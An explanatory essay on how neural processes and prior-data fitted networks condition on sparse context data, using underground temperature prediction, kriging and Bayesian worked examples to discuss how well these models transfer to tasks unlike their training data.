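# In-Context Conditioning and Out-of-Distribution Transfer from Sparse Local Data

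## What does it mean for a model to condition on local observations?

In-context conditioning adapts a trained neural network to a new place or system without further training. The network takes a few measurements from the new setting and an unmeasured point, and predicts the value at that point. Changing the measurements can change the prediction, but the network's weights (the numbers learned during training) stay fixed. The best-known examples are large language models, which can pick up a pattern from a few examples in a prompt. Researchers now also use in-context conditioning for numerical data, particularly in the earth sciences, where a single measurement can be very expensive.

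Underground temperature is a good first example because measuring it directly requires drilling a hole. *In-context learning enables continental-scale subsurface temperature prediction from sparse local observations* (O'Malley, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes In-Context Earth, a small transformer with about 830,000 weights. Its input is a list of twenty-one items. Twenty are borehole readings, each with a position, depth, ground elevation and temperature. The last is the undrilled point where the model predicts the temperature, which has a position, depth and elevation but zeros in place of the temperature. The model outputs a probability for each of 128 temperature intervals, so its prediction can represent wide or lopsided uncertainty as well as a best guess.

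The twenty readings are the context set, the observations the model has at prediction time. Each observation pairs an input with its measured value. The undrilled point is the query, the input whose value the model must predict. The context set and the query come from the same task, meaning one underlying function, region or system. Here the task is the temperature field in the rock around the query. To use the model in Alberta, O'Malley and colleagues gave it twenty readings from Alberta without changing its weights.

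A more familiar design maps latitude, longitude and depth directly to temperature. Such a network stores the temperature map in its weights, so it has no basis for predictions in a country missing from its training data. In-Context Earth could in principle also memorize temperatures by location, since every item in its list includes a position. To prevent this, O'Malley and colleagues shift the coordinates of each training example so that the group of points centres on zero, then rotate the group by a random angle about the vertical axis. This keeps only the boreholes' positions relative to one another. The input still includes ground elevation, which may give some hint of location.

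Fine-tuning is the other usual route to a new region. An engineer trains the network further on local data, which changes the weights and produces a separate copy of the model for each region. This is delicate with only twenty readings, because 830,000 weights can fit twenty temperatures in countless ways and someone has to decide when to stop training. In-context conditioning fits all the weights earlier, on tasks with plentiful data.

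### One round of training

A transformer's design does not guarantee that it will use a context set well. It has to be trained repeatedly on the same kind of problem, with known answers. Santoni, Charles and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba Flow Matching Neural Processes*, call each such problem an episode, which consists of one dataset split randomly into observations and queries.

In each round of training, the training program draws a task and takes some points from it, each an input with its measured value. It splits these points into a context set and one or more queries, and hides the queries' values from the network. The network then produces a predictive distribution for each query. The program scores each distribution by the probability it gave to the hidden value, usually as a negative logarithm, so lower is better. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.001 on the true value give scores of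 0.7, 2.3 and 6.9, so a confident mistake is penalized much more than an uncertain prediction. The program then adjusts the network's weights to lower the score and moves on to another task.

In *Conditional Neural Processes*, Garnelo, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2018) choose the size of the context set at random in each round, so that the network trains on very few observations as well as many. O'Malley and colleagues pick a borehole reading as the target, find its forty nearest neighbours and keep twenty of them at random. Their score also penalises an error of many degrees more than a small one. Their tasks are unusual because they are neighbourhoods cut from a single national dataset. Two nearby targets can share most of their context, so the number of training examples is a poor guide to the number of different tasks.

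### What the training objective rewards

The best possible outcome of this loop has a name in statistics. Write D for the context set, x for the query, y for its unknown value and t for the task. Before any observations come in there is a prior, p(t), which is simply how often the training procedure draws each task. The observations make some tasks more plausible and others less so, and the updated probabilities are p(t | D). Each task implies its own prediction for the query, p(y | x, t). Averaging those predictions, with every task counted by its updated probability, gives the posterior predictive distribution:

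p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, t) p(t | D) dt

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, proved that this distribution minimises the expected score. The reasoning is short. Imagine collecting all the training rounds in which one particular context set D and one particular query x turn up. The hidden value y differs from round to round, because several tasks can produce the same observations and because measurements are noisy. The proportions in which its values occur are exactly p(y | x, D). If the network outputs some distribution q for this D and x, its average score over those rounds is the cross-entropy between p and q, which splits into two parts:

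cross-entropy(p, q) = entropy(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The entropy depends only on the tasks, so no choice of weights can reduce it. The KL divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. For every context set and query, the average score is therefore lowest when the network outputs the posterior predictive distribution. The network does not need to compute p(t | D) to do this, because the Bayesian update is implicit in the mapping it has learned from observations to predictions.

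Müller and colleagues tested how closely real networks match the exact answer, using random smooth curves for which it can be calculated. They drew the curves from a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any set of points are jointly Gaussian). The network's means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and the match improved with the number of training datasets. In a harder version, the smoothness of the curves was also unknown, so no exact formula exists. The network scored better than two standard approximations on this version and ran more than 200 times faster than either.

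Those tests used new curves from the same prior that had generated the training curves, and the proof likewise covers only an average over context sets that the training tasks can produce. It also assumes that the network is flexible enough to represent the right answer and that training finds it. A prior's support is the set of tasks to which it gives non-zero probability, and Bayes' rule cannot move probability outside the support, however many observations arrive. For a context set that no training task could have produced, the formula is undefined and the proof does not apply. A trained network's behavior there depends on its learned prior, meaning the expectations about possible tasks that training has built into its weights, and on how the network happens to extend those expectations.

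### Neural processes and prior-data fitted networks

Two research traditions use this scheme. The older one began with the conditional neural process of Garnelo and colleagues. A neural process is a network trained on many small datasets to map a context set and a query to a predictive distribution. In one experiment, they treated each image of a handwritten digit as a task, with pixel coordinates as inputs and brightness as the value. Given only a single black pixel at the edge of the image, which carries almost no information, the network fell back on its learned prior and returned roughly the average of all the digits. As more pixels were added, the prediction came closer to the actual digit.

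Garnelo and colleagues say that their networks do not implement Bayesian inference directly, and that the predictions need not agree with any single prior. For example, in a true probability distribution over functions, averaging over the possible values at one point must leave the predictions at other points unchanged, but a neural process does not guarantee this. *On the Conditioning Consistency Gap in Conditional Neural Processes* (2026) notes that researchers had acknowledged the problem since the first papers but had not measured how large it is.

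The other tradition comes from Müller and colleagues, who trained a transformer on simulated datasets to approximate the posterior predictive distribution under the simulator's prior. They named this kind of model a prior-data fitted network, or PFN. Building one requires only a program that generates datasets. The program might draw a random smoothness and scale, draw a curve with those properties, and read off its values at random points. Designers can build any assumption they can simulate into the prior, including assumptions that the usual Bayesian algorithms can't handle.

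Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, find that neural processes and PFNs have similar architectures but differ in their training data, which are fixed real-world datasets for neural processes and freshly simulated ones for PFNs. In practice, the division is not strict. Garnelo and colleagues also trained neural processes on simulated curves, and Santoni and colleagues train one architecture both on simulated fields and on records from American weather stations. Still, the source of the tasks matters for transfer. A simulator can generate unlimited tasks, and its designer knows what they contain, but they may not resemble the real world. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, want a PFN's prior to cover as much as possible because its designers cannot foresee every task it will be used for. Field data are realistic but finite, and nobody has written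 down the prior they imply. In-Context Earth learned from field data, so its prior depends on which American boreholes were in that data.

### How attention weighs the observations

The first neural processes turned each observation in the context set into a list of numbers, averaged the lists, and used that one average for every query. A query right beside a borehole therefore received the same summary as a query far from any borehole.

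*Attentive Neural Processes* (2019) replaced the mean with attention, the operation at the heart of the transformer. From each observation the network computes a key, which serves for matching, and a content vector, which holds the information to pass on. From the query it computes a matching vector of its own, q. The share of attention that observation i receives is

share of i = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

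where kᵢ is the observation's key and d is the length of the vectors. The shares are positive and add up to one. The network sums the content vectors in these proportions, and further layers turn the result into a prediction. Jenson, Navott and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Spatiotemporal Inference with Biased Scan Attention Transformer Neural Processes*, model their version on kernel regression, an old statistical method that predicts by averaging observations according to their similarity to the query. In a transformer, training determines what counts as similar.

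The shares of attention depend on the context set and the query, so the network recomputes them for every prediction. The trained weights, which determine how it computes keys, contents and matching vectors, stay fixed. A frozen network can therefore give a different answer when the observations change.

Observations can also attend to one another before the query attends to them. *Attentive Neural Processes* explains that this helps when many observations overlap, because the query then needs to give high weight to only one or a few of them. Five boreholes in one oil field provide less information about the surrounding county than five spread across it, and a network can detect this only if it compares the readings with one another. *Characterizing the Representational Capacity of Neural Processes* (2026) ranks averaging the observations lowest, weighting them by the query higher, and letting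 them all attend to one another highest. In many designs, queries attend to observations but not to other queries, so adding a query does not change the existing predictions.

### Kriging, the classical rival

Statisticians were predicting from scattered local observations long before neural networks could. Their standard method is kriging, named after the South African mining engineer Danie Krige and formalized by the French mathematician Georges Matheron in the 1960s. Kriging predicts the value at a query point as a weighted average of the observations, with weights from a fitted model of how similarity falls with distance.

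That model is the variogram. *Kriging and Gaussian processes* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to compute half the squared temperature difference for every pair of boreholes, group the pairs into bins by distance apart, average within each bin, and fit a smooth curve to the averages. The curve normally rises, since distant boreholes differ more than close ones. Its height just above distance zero is the nugget, which reflects measurement error and variation too fine for the spacing of the holes. The height at which the curve levels off is the sill, and the distance at which it does so is the range. Beyond the range, a borehole's temperature gives almost no information about the query's departure from the regional average.

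Given the curve, solving a small set of linear equations gives the weights that minimise the expected squared error. In the most common form, ordinary kriging, the weights must add up to one, which removes the need to know the region's average temperature. Universal kriging adds a trend, such as the steady rise of temperature with depth.

Suppose we use kriging to predict the temperature at a point about 10 km from each of three boreholes, one to the west and two to the east, with the eastern two only 1 km apart. With an exponential variogram whose distance scale is 10 km, and no nugget, the western borehole gets 48.6 per cent of the weight and the eastern ones get 25.7 per cent each. If the western borehole reads 40 °C and the others 50 °C, kriging predicts 45.1 °C, whereas a plain average would give 46.7 °C. The eastern pair counts for little more than one observation because its readings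 are largely redundant. Attention among observations makes it possible for a transformer to discount redundancy too.

Kriging also conditions on local observations. If the field is a Gaussian process with a known mean and covariance, the kriging prediction is the posterior predictive mean. Kriging therefore differs from a transformer mainly in its prior. Once an analyst has fixed the variogram, kriging's weights and stated error depend on the borehole locations but not on the measured values. A transformer can compute its keys from the measured values too, so one very hot reading may change the weights on the others. O'Malley and colleagues argue that kriging smooths away sharp local anomalies because it uses only the similarity between pairs of points. An advantage of kriging is that its variogram has about three parameters, which anyone can inspect and an analyst can refit for each new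 field.

Refitting the variogram needs data, though, and twenty boreholes make only 190 pairs, which leaves few in each bin once they are divided among several distance bins. An analyst with so few may well borrow a variogram from another region, and then kriging also applies a prior from one region to another.

### Three kinds of shift and two kinds of region

Data are out-of-distribution when they come from a different distribution than the training data. For a model that reads a context set, this can mean a change in the inputs, the tasks, or the rule linking inputs to values.

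In what is usually called covariate shift, the points lie in unfamiliar positions, for example deeper in the ground or further apart, but the relation between input and value stays the same. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines it as a change in p(x) with p(y | x) unchanged. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) also singles out the case where the query comes from a different distribution than the observations around it, as with a deep query and twenty shallow readings.

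The clearest example of a change in tasks comes from a synthetic experiment. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) train transformers on linear tasks, y = w·x plus optional noise, where the vector w defines the task. Each w has length one, so the possible tasks form a sphere, here in ten dimensions. The training vectors are drawn only from a cap on that sphere, the region within some angle of a fixed pole, and the test vectors come from outside the cap. The inputs keep the same distribution, and every task is still linear.

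An input-output rule is new, in the sense that matters for transfer, when the values follow a form that no training task had. For example, the relation might be quadratic instead of linear, or moving groundwater might carry heat through the rock when every training example had heat that spread by conduction alone. This definition is narrower than the textbook definition of concept shift, which covers any change in p(y | x). Any two tasks differ in p(y | x), and the context set is meant to handle these differences. Whether a task counts as having a new rule depends partly on how broadly one defines the family of tasks.

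Moving a model to another country can bring all of these changes at once. *Quantifying geographic domain shift to decouple the geospatial transferability of human mobility* (2026) studies models that generate travel flows. It focuses on changes in the inputs because the values to be predicted in an unseen area are unknown. A context set helps a little by supplying a few measured values from the new area.

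The word "region" also needs care, because it can mean a place on a map or a part of the space of possible tasks. Places that are close on the map can pose very different tasks. In northern California, In-Context Earth predicts about 50 °C at a depth of 2 km in the northern Sierra Nevada and about 250 °C at 3 km in the Geysers geothermal field. Conversely, a quiet sedimentary basin in Alberta might have a temperature field much like one in Kansas. Success on another continent shows that a model can make predictions for places absent from its training data. It shows transfer to unfamiliar tasks only if the temperature fields there differ from those in the training data. That difference is harder to establish for temperature fields than for tasks defined by vectors on a sphere, where we can measure the angle between two tasks directly.

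## When can a few observations move a learned prior?

A model can transfer to an unfamiliar region only if observations from that region can outweigh what it learned elsewhere. The number of observations needed depends on the learned prior, and we can calculate it exactly in a simple case.

Rock gets hotter with depth, at a rate called the temperature gradient. Suppose the gradients of the training regions follow a normal distribution with mean 25 °C/km and standard deviation 5. Each reading equals its region's gradient plus normal noise, also with standard deviation 5. We now give the model readings from a hot region, which average 45, and have it predict one more reading from the same region.

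Write θ for the region's unknown gradient, μ and τ for the mean and standard deviation of the prior, σ for the standard deviation of the noise, and ȳ for the average of n readings. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by the probability of the readings, so the posterior density of θ is proportional to

exp( −(θ − μ)² / 2τ² − n(θ − ȳ)² / 2σ² )

The exponent is quadratic in θ, so the posterior is normal too. Its mean is the point where the derivative of the exponent is zero:

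posterior mean = μ + w(ȳ − μ), where w = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

The prior therefore has the same weight as σ²/τ² readings, which here is one. The estimate is 35 after one reading, when w is 1/2, 41 after four, and about 44 after twenty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes the same trade-off for in-context learning, where noisier data pull the estimate towards the prior mean and a wider prior gives the data more weight.

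If the training regions had been more alike, with a standard deviation of 1, the prior would carry as much weight as 25 readings. Twenty readings would then move the estimate only to about 34, and reaching 41 would take a hundred. The posterior's standard deviation is σ/√(n + σ²/τ²), which after twenty readings is 1.1 for the wide prior and 0.7 for the narrow one. So the narrow prior gives a much worse estimate with a smaller stated uncertainty, and the true value lies about fifteen posterior standard deviations from that estimate. As in kriging with a fixed variogram, surprising readings do not widen the stated uncertainty.

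Now suppose half the training regions had a gradient of exactly 20 and the other half exactly 30. A reading of 45 multiplies the odds in favour of 30 by e⁸, or about 3,000. That one reading moves the estimate almost all the way to 30, but further readings can't move it above 30 because it is always a weighted average of 20 and 30.

| Readings, averaging 45 | Normal prior, standard deviation 5 | Normal prior, standard deviation 1 | Only 20 or 30 |
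|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| 4 | 41.0 | 27.8 | 30.0 |
| 20 | 44.0 | 33.9 | 30.0 |
| 100 | 44.8 | 41.0 | 30.0 |

Nagler (2023), in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, proved a general version of this for classification. Under certain conditions, as the context set grows, the exact prediction converges to that of the task in the prior's support that is closest to the true one in KL divergence. A large support may contain a task very close to the true one.

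More data can also make the prediction worse. Suppose the 20-or-30 prior is used in a region whose true gradient is 26. After one reading of 26, the estimate happens to be 26.0, because the posterior gives 30 a probability of about 0.6. After twenty readings averaging 26, the estimate is 30.0. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (Müller, Hollmann and Hutter, 2024) gives a similar example with a fair coin and a prior that allows only a 0.3 or 0.6 chance of heads. The prediction starts close to 0.5 and drifts to 0.6 as the tosses accumulate.

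### The price of a wide prior

A narrow prior slows the correction, and a gap in a prior's support can prevent the correction entirely. Widening the prior can help with both problems, but it makes estimates less accurate in ordinary places. In a region with a gradient of 25 °C/km, the typical error after one reading is 2.5 °C/km with the wide prior and 0.2 °C/km with the narrow one.

Designers can also change how quickly a prior's tails fall off. Under our wide normal prior, only about one region in 32,000 has a gradient above 45. Under a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same centre and scale, about one in 70 does. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, find that heavier tails help a model identify the right task after a shift in tasks, but hurt performance on new tasks when training data are limited.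 A few extreme tasks can then dominate the training sample, which makes it less representative of the other tasks. I expect this problem to matter more for a model trained on a finite set of boreholes than for one trained with a simulator.

*Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (Ma and Wang, 2025) proves that a transformer trained on a mixture of easy and hard tasks can achieve the best possible rate of improvement on moderately shifted tasks, provided the shifted distribution lies within a fixed chi-squared divergence of the training prior. This divergence is infinite if the new tasks include any that the prior rules out, and it grows very quickly with the size of the shift even if they don't. Moving our whole normal distribution from a mean of 25 to a mean of 45 gives a divergence of about nine million, so such a guarantee is probably not much help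 in the hot region.

### Five sources of error

The calculations so far assume exact Bayesian updating, which a trained network only approximates. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) splits a network's squared error on its training distribution into two parts. The first, the posterior variance, is the uncertainty that remains after exact updating. In our example, it falls from 12.5 after one reading to 1.2 after twenty. The second, the Bayes gap, is the difference between the network's prediction and the exact Bayesian prediction.

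Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, extend this accounting to a PFN used on tasks unlike its prior. They compare its average log score with that of an oracle that knows every task exactly, and split the difference into five terms:

excess error = coverage + λ (amortisation + context + transport) + (1 − λ) off-support

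Here λ is the share of the new tasks that the prior can express, meaning those we could obtain by drawing tasks from the prior and reweighting them. Tasks with context sets larger than any in training fall outside this share. Suppose we apply the model to many hot regions whose gradients are spread narrowly around 45. Then λ is 1 under the normal prior, where such regions are rare but possible, and 0 under the 20-or-30 prior, which rules them out.

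The context error comes from having few observations, and even the exact posterior predictive distribution has it. The error averages 0.20 after one reading and 0.02 after twenty, over regions drawn from our wide normal prior.

The amortisation error is the average KL divergence between the exact prediction and the network's, again over the prior's own regions. ("Amortised" means training does the inference once, in advance, for all later datasets.) If exact updating gives 41 after four readings and the network gives 39 with the same spread, the divergence for that context set is about 0.07. But regions this hot are so rare under the prior that mistakes there hardly affect the average, so a network can have almost no amortisation error and still do badly in them.

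The transport term corrects for this. It is the covariance, across the prior's tasks, between how over-represented a task is in the new setting and the network's error on that task. In the hot regions it is positive even for exact updating, because the prior pulls the estimate towards 25. The extra error is about 1.25 after one reading, 0.25 after four and 0.02 after twenty. If all the new regions had gradients near 25, the term would be negative, about −0.08 after one reading, because those regions are easier than average.

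Coverage error is the distance from the true task to the nearest task in the prior's support. It is zero for the normal prior. For the 20-or-30 prior, the nearest task to 45 is 30, so the coverage error is 15²/(2 × 5²) = 4.5, and further observations do not reduce it.

The off-support term compares the network with that nearest task. Exact updating ends up at 30, so its off-support term is about zero. A network that predicted 44 with the right spread would have an off-support term of −4.48, which would cancel nearly all of the coverage error. A network's error can therefore be lower than the coverage error. Only the transport and off-support terms can be negative.

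Researchers can estimate the context and amortisation errors when the prior is simple enough to give a near-exact answer. Hülskamp and colleagues write that nobody has yet measured coverage, transport or off-support error for PFNs. Measuring them directly would require knowing the true tasks in the new setting, and for underground temperature those are what we are trying to predict. Several groups have tried to score simulated priors by comparing the simulated datasets with real ones, with limited success.

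### How close do networks come to exact updating?

There used to be little evidence on amortisation error. In the harder of the 2021 tests by Müller and colleagues, the network beat the reference methods, so the test could not show how far the network was from the exact answer. *Universal priors* (2026) avoids this problem by training a transformer on a prior small enough for the exact estimator to be calculated, and finds that the transformer comes very close to it.

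Hülskamp and colleagues built a stronger reference for a more realistic prior, in which small random neural networks supplied yes-or-no labels. They trained versions of TabICLv2, a PFN for tabular data, on datasets from this prior. To compute the reference, they used Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws samples from a posterior by a long random walk, and ran 24 chains of 60,000 steps for each test task. TabICLv2 came very close to the reference for context sets of 4 to 4,096 observations, though the reference was still slightly better.

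The remaining error was concentrated in a few queries, mostly near the boundary between the two labels. The worst tenth of the queries accounted for 60 to 66 per cent of it with 64 observations, and over 80 per cent with 1,024 or more. When the inputs were stretched by factors of 1.5 to 3 and the rule linking them to labels was left unchanged, the gap between network and reference grew with the stretch at every context size from 64 upwards. So a good average match under the prior does not guarantee a good match on unusual inputs, even when the exact answer is well defined.

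*BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes software for this kind of inference, contrasts it with MCMC. A converged MCMC run returns the posterior of the assumed model, even if that model describes reality badly. When real data differ from the training simulations, a trained network's output can deviate from that posterior, and its stated uncertainty may no longer correspond to any coherent Bayesian update.

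A network's design can also prevent it from matching the posterior on ordinary data. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter trained a PFN to estimate a coin's chance of heads, then gave it contexts containing only heads. Its prediction stayed the same however many heads they added, because an attention-weighted average of identical items is the same for two items as for fifty. A network of this design would treat twenty identical readings of 45 as one, so our estimate would stay near 35 when it should reach 44. Real readings are rarely identical, so the problem is probably less severe in the field.

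Nobody can compute a reference for realistic priors, so Hülskamp and colleagues also tested whether independently trained networks agree. They trained groups of four networks that differed only in random seed and training data. More training data steadily reduced the error due to limited data, but the disagreement levelled off after about 10,000 training datasets. Beyond that point, how often two TabICLv2 networks chose different labels fell only from 9.1 to 7.6 per cent. Increasing the number of weights from 1.5 million to 9 million lowered this disagreement rate on real datasets from 7.5 to 5.9 per cent.

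They then compared full-size networks on 30 real datasets within the prior's range and 38 that exceeded it or had a shifted split between context and queries. Median disagreement between the predicted probabilities was about four times higher in the second group. Those datasets were also much larger and had more columns, so the result is only suggestive evidence about support. Disagreement is still a useful warning sign because it can be computed without knowing the correct answers. But it misses any error the networks share, as when four networks all predict 39 and exact updating gives 41.

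Averaging the networks' predictions removes some of the error. The expected log score of the averaged prediction is never worse than the networks' average expected log score, whether or not the task lies in the prior's support. In these experiments with the smaller networks, averaging improved the score by 1.7 to 3.1 per cent.

### When the query itself is evidence

*Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues, 2026) shows that under common priors, the query's inputs, as well as the context set, change which task is most plausible. In the usual account of a PFN, the network infers the task from the context set alone and then applies it to the query.

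Suppose that in the 20-or-30 prior, regions with a gradient of 20 lie on low ground, around 0.5 km above sea level, and regions with a gradient of 30 lie around 1.5 km. Borehole elevations within a region vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 km. A query at 1.5 km is then strong evidence for a gradient of 30 before the model has a single reading. The exact posterior takes this into account:

weight of a task ∝ prior × probability of the readings × probability of the boreholes' elevations × probability of the query's elevation

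Kobialka and colleagues call a prior separable if the distribution of inputs is independent of the rule linking inputs to values. Under a separable prior, the two elevation factors carry no information about the gradient and cancel. Nagler pointed out this assumption in 2023 and considered the alternative unintuitive. But the priors behind TabPFN, TabICL and Mitra, three PFNs for tabular data, mix different kinds of simulated datasets. Kobialka and colleagues prove that a mixture of two separable priors stays separable only if both have the same prior over input distributions or the same prior over rules. The mixtures in these three models meet neither condition.

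They also tested what a network learns in practice, using a small non-separable prior for which the exact answers can be computed. With two observations in the context set, a standard TabICL network closely matched the prediction that uses the query as evidence. Comparing the network with a prediction that ignored this evidence would have overstated its error by a factor of about 95. The MCMC comparison by Hülskamp and colleagues avoids this problem because they drew the inputs and the labelling rules independently.

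As the context set grows, the influence of a typical query fades, but the inputs of the observations can do lasting harm if the true task lies outside the prior. For example, a region might lie on low ground and have a gradient of 30, when the prior includes each of these but never both together. On average, each borehole's elevation favours the low-ground task by 1²/(2 × 0.2²) = 12.5 units of log-probability, while each temperature reading favours the gradient of 30 by only 10²/(2 × 5²) = 2. Exact updating therefore settles on the low-ground task's gradient of 20, and more boreholes only strengthen that conclusion, whereas with a separable prior it would have settled on 30.

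Kobialka and colleagues prove that this loss of accuracy can be arbitrarily large. A link between inputs and rules can also help when it holds in the new setting, and they do not know whether current PFNs gain or lose from it on balance. When they trained a version of TabICL to use extra unlabelled rows, its accuracy on real datasets rose by 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points. In-Context Earth could show similar effects because it takes elevation as an input and learned from real neighbourhoods, where elevation and heat may well be correlated.

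### Predictions outside the support

Exact updating cannot leave the prior's support, but training pushes a network towards exact updating only on datasets that the prior can produce. *Fitting Bayesian stable isotope mixing models in under a second* (2026) states the same condition. In practice, no training run on the 20-or-30 prior will contain twenty readings that average 45. Such a dataset is possible because normal noise has no upper limit, but its average is more than thirteen standard deviations too high even for a region with a gradient of 30. The exact answer for that dataset is still 30, but training does not teach the network to give it.

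We can't easily predict what the network does instead. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter trained a PFN on step functions and then gave it less and less probable data. Its predictions moved away from the exact posterior and towards the value of the nearest observation. In our hot region, copying the nearest reading would give roughly 45, which is more accurate than exact updating under the 20-or-30 prior. In a separate experiment, they trained 100 small networks on only the inputs 0 and 1, and the networks' predictions for inputs in between varied widely.

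Departing from Bayes sometimes improves predictions. The same authors trained a PFN on sine waves and straight sloping lines, then tested it on a sloping sine wave, a combination absent from training. With a few observations, the exact posterior could approximate this curve by averaging sines and lines. With many observations, it settled on a wrong answer, as in our 26 °C/km example. The network kept predicting a sloping sine, which was a better prediction even though it was a worse approximation to the posterior.

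Nagler's explanation of why PFNs learn from context sets larger than any in training may apply here. He treats the trained network as a statistical procedure, tuned by training, that turns datasets into predictions. Such a procedure can improve with more data even where it matches no Bayesian posterior. Whether it improves depends on how it weighs individual observations and whether it relies mainly on those near the query. This shows that learning beyond the prior is possible, but not which networks will do it.

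Müller and colleagues note in a 2025 position paper that PFNs sometimes generalise beyond their prior's support and sometimes fail within it, and they list the reasons as an open problem. Goddard and colleagues found transformers that beat the optimal Bayesian estimator on tasks outside the training range because they had failed to match it. The training objective rewards matching that estimator, so it cannot by itself explain why the networks' deviations from it help outside the training range.

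## How varied must the training tasks be?

Whether a network departs usefully from exact updating depends heavily on its training tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) posed this question in its current form in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They varied only the number of different tasks in the training data and tested whether the transformer could handle new ones.

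Each of their tasks is a vector w of eight numbers. An input x is also a vector of eight numbers, and its measured value y is w·x plus noise with a variance of 0.25. Before training, they draw M task vectors from a standard normal distribution, and every training sequence uses one of these M. They draw new inputs and noise for every sequence, so no sequence repeats, although each task appears many times. A sequence holds 16 examples, and the transformer predicts each value from the examples before it.

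An advantage of this setup is that we can calculate exactly what two ideal predictors would do. One of them knows the M training tasks and allows for no others. It weights each task by how well that task fits the context set, and takes the average:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, where pᵢ ∝ exp( −Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ² )

Here wᵢ is the i-th training task, the inner sum runs over the observations, and σ² is the noise variance. This is the 20-or-30 prior again, with M tasks instead of two, and it gives the lowest possible training error. A transformer that matches it has found a memorising solution. The other ideal predictor allows w to be any vector from the normal distribution. Its estimate is ridge regression, which is least squares with a pull towards zero:

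ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

The rows of X are the observed inputs, y lists their values, and I is the identity matrix. No predictor does better on new tasks from that distribution.

### Counting tasks

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer closely matched the memorising predictor, doing as well as possible on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. As the number of training tasks grew, the transformer's error on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression, much faster than the memorising predictor's did.

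Memorising the training tasks is a poor substitute for learning a general rule here. Even with 32,768 training tasks, the one nearest to a typical new task is about 0.9 away, which by itself gives a squared error of about 0.8, more than three times the noise variance. Halving that distance would take 256 times as many tasks, because the tasks have eight dimensions. The transformer trained on 32,768 tasks nevertheless predicted new tasks about as well as ridge regression, though its error on the training tasks was higher than the memorising predictor's. Raventós and colleagues also tried blurring the memorised tasks by replacing each with a small normal distribution of the best possible width, but the transformer still did better on new tasks.

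The threshold they report is the number of tasks at which extra training data stops favouring the memorising solution. They doubled and quadrupled the number of training sequences while keeping the number of tasks, M, fixed. More repetition of the same tasks should push a network towards memorising them, and it did up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks. From 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks, more training moved the predictions towards ridge regression instead. Even well below the threshold, the transformer was much better than the memorising predictor on new tasks.

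The threshold also depends on the network. For a transformer with four layers instead of eight and half the width, it lay between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and making this small network wider or deeper raised it. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, lowered the threshold, but the networks also became less accurate. The threshold roughly doubled each time the researchers doubled the number of dimensions, from 8 to 16 and then to 32. The space of possible tasks grows much faster, exponentially with its dimension.

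The test tasks, which the paper calls "fundamentally new", are not in the training set, but they come from the same normal distribution as the M training tasks. The field equivalent would be to train on randomly chosen American counties and test on others chosen the same way.

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, show that the number of tasks can't be judged separately from the amount of data. Their tasks are topics, each a fixed set of word probabilities, and each document is a run of words drawn from one topic. The general rule here is to count the words so far and add one to each count, so that no word gets a probability of zero. It works for any topic. The memorising solution stores the training topics and infers which one the document came from. (Cagnetta and Christensen call this solution specialised, because it stores topics and not documents.)

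They calculate that the number of documents needed to learn the general rule does not depend on the number of topics, and that the memorising solution replaces the general rule only when the training text contains more words than there are word probabilities to learn. For example, 512 topics and a vocabulary of 32 words give 16,384 probabilities, which equals the number of words in 128 documents of 128 words each. One-layer transformers matched both predictions. Their error on new topics fell early, stayed low over a range of data sizes that widened with the number of topics, and rose again once there was enough text to learn the training topics individually.

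Under this theory, more data always leads to memorising eventually, unless something limits the network's size or its training. Raventós and colleagues saw the opposite above the threshold, even though their transformer had enough data to memorise the tasks. It trained on about two billion measured values, and storing 32,768 tasks takes only 262,144 numbers. Limited network size may explain the disagreement, since enlarging the small transformer raised its threshold, but this is a guess.

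### Testing outside the training range

Goddard and colleagues used a similar setup but trained only on tasks from a cap around one pole of their ten-dimensional sphere of tasks. They trained twelve transformers, with caps extending 15°, 30°, and so on up to 180° from the pole, and gave each context 50 examples. They then measured the error in narrow bands at increasing angles from the pole, out to the opposite pole.

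Transformers trained on tasks from caps smaller than about 120° learned a specialised solution, doing well on new tasks inside the cap and badly outside it. With larger caps, the error was low at every angle, including at the far pole. Adding noise with a variance of 0.25 raised this threshold to about 135°.

A 120° cap extends two thirds of the way from one pole to the other, but in ten dimensions it covers about 94 per cent of the sphere, and a 135° cap covers more than 99 per cent. So by the time these transformers generalise, their training leaves out very little of the task space by volume. Some of the missing tasks are still far from any in training, since the far pole is 60° from the edge of a 120° cap. Volume does not seem to determine when the transformers generalise, because in three dimensions the same cap covers only 75 per cent of the sphere, and the change to generalising still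 came near 120°. This threshold also stayed near 120° for networks with two, three and ten layers. Dimension and depth both moved the threshold on the number of tasks, so the two thresholds probably reflect different things.

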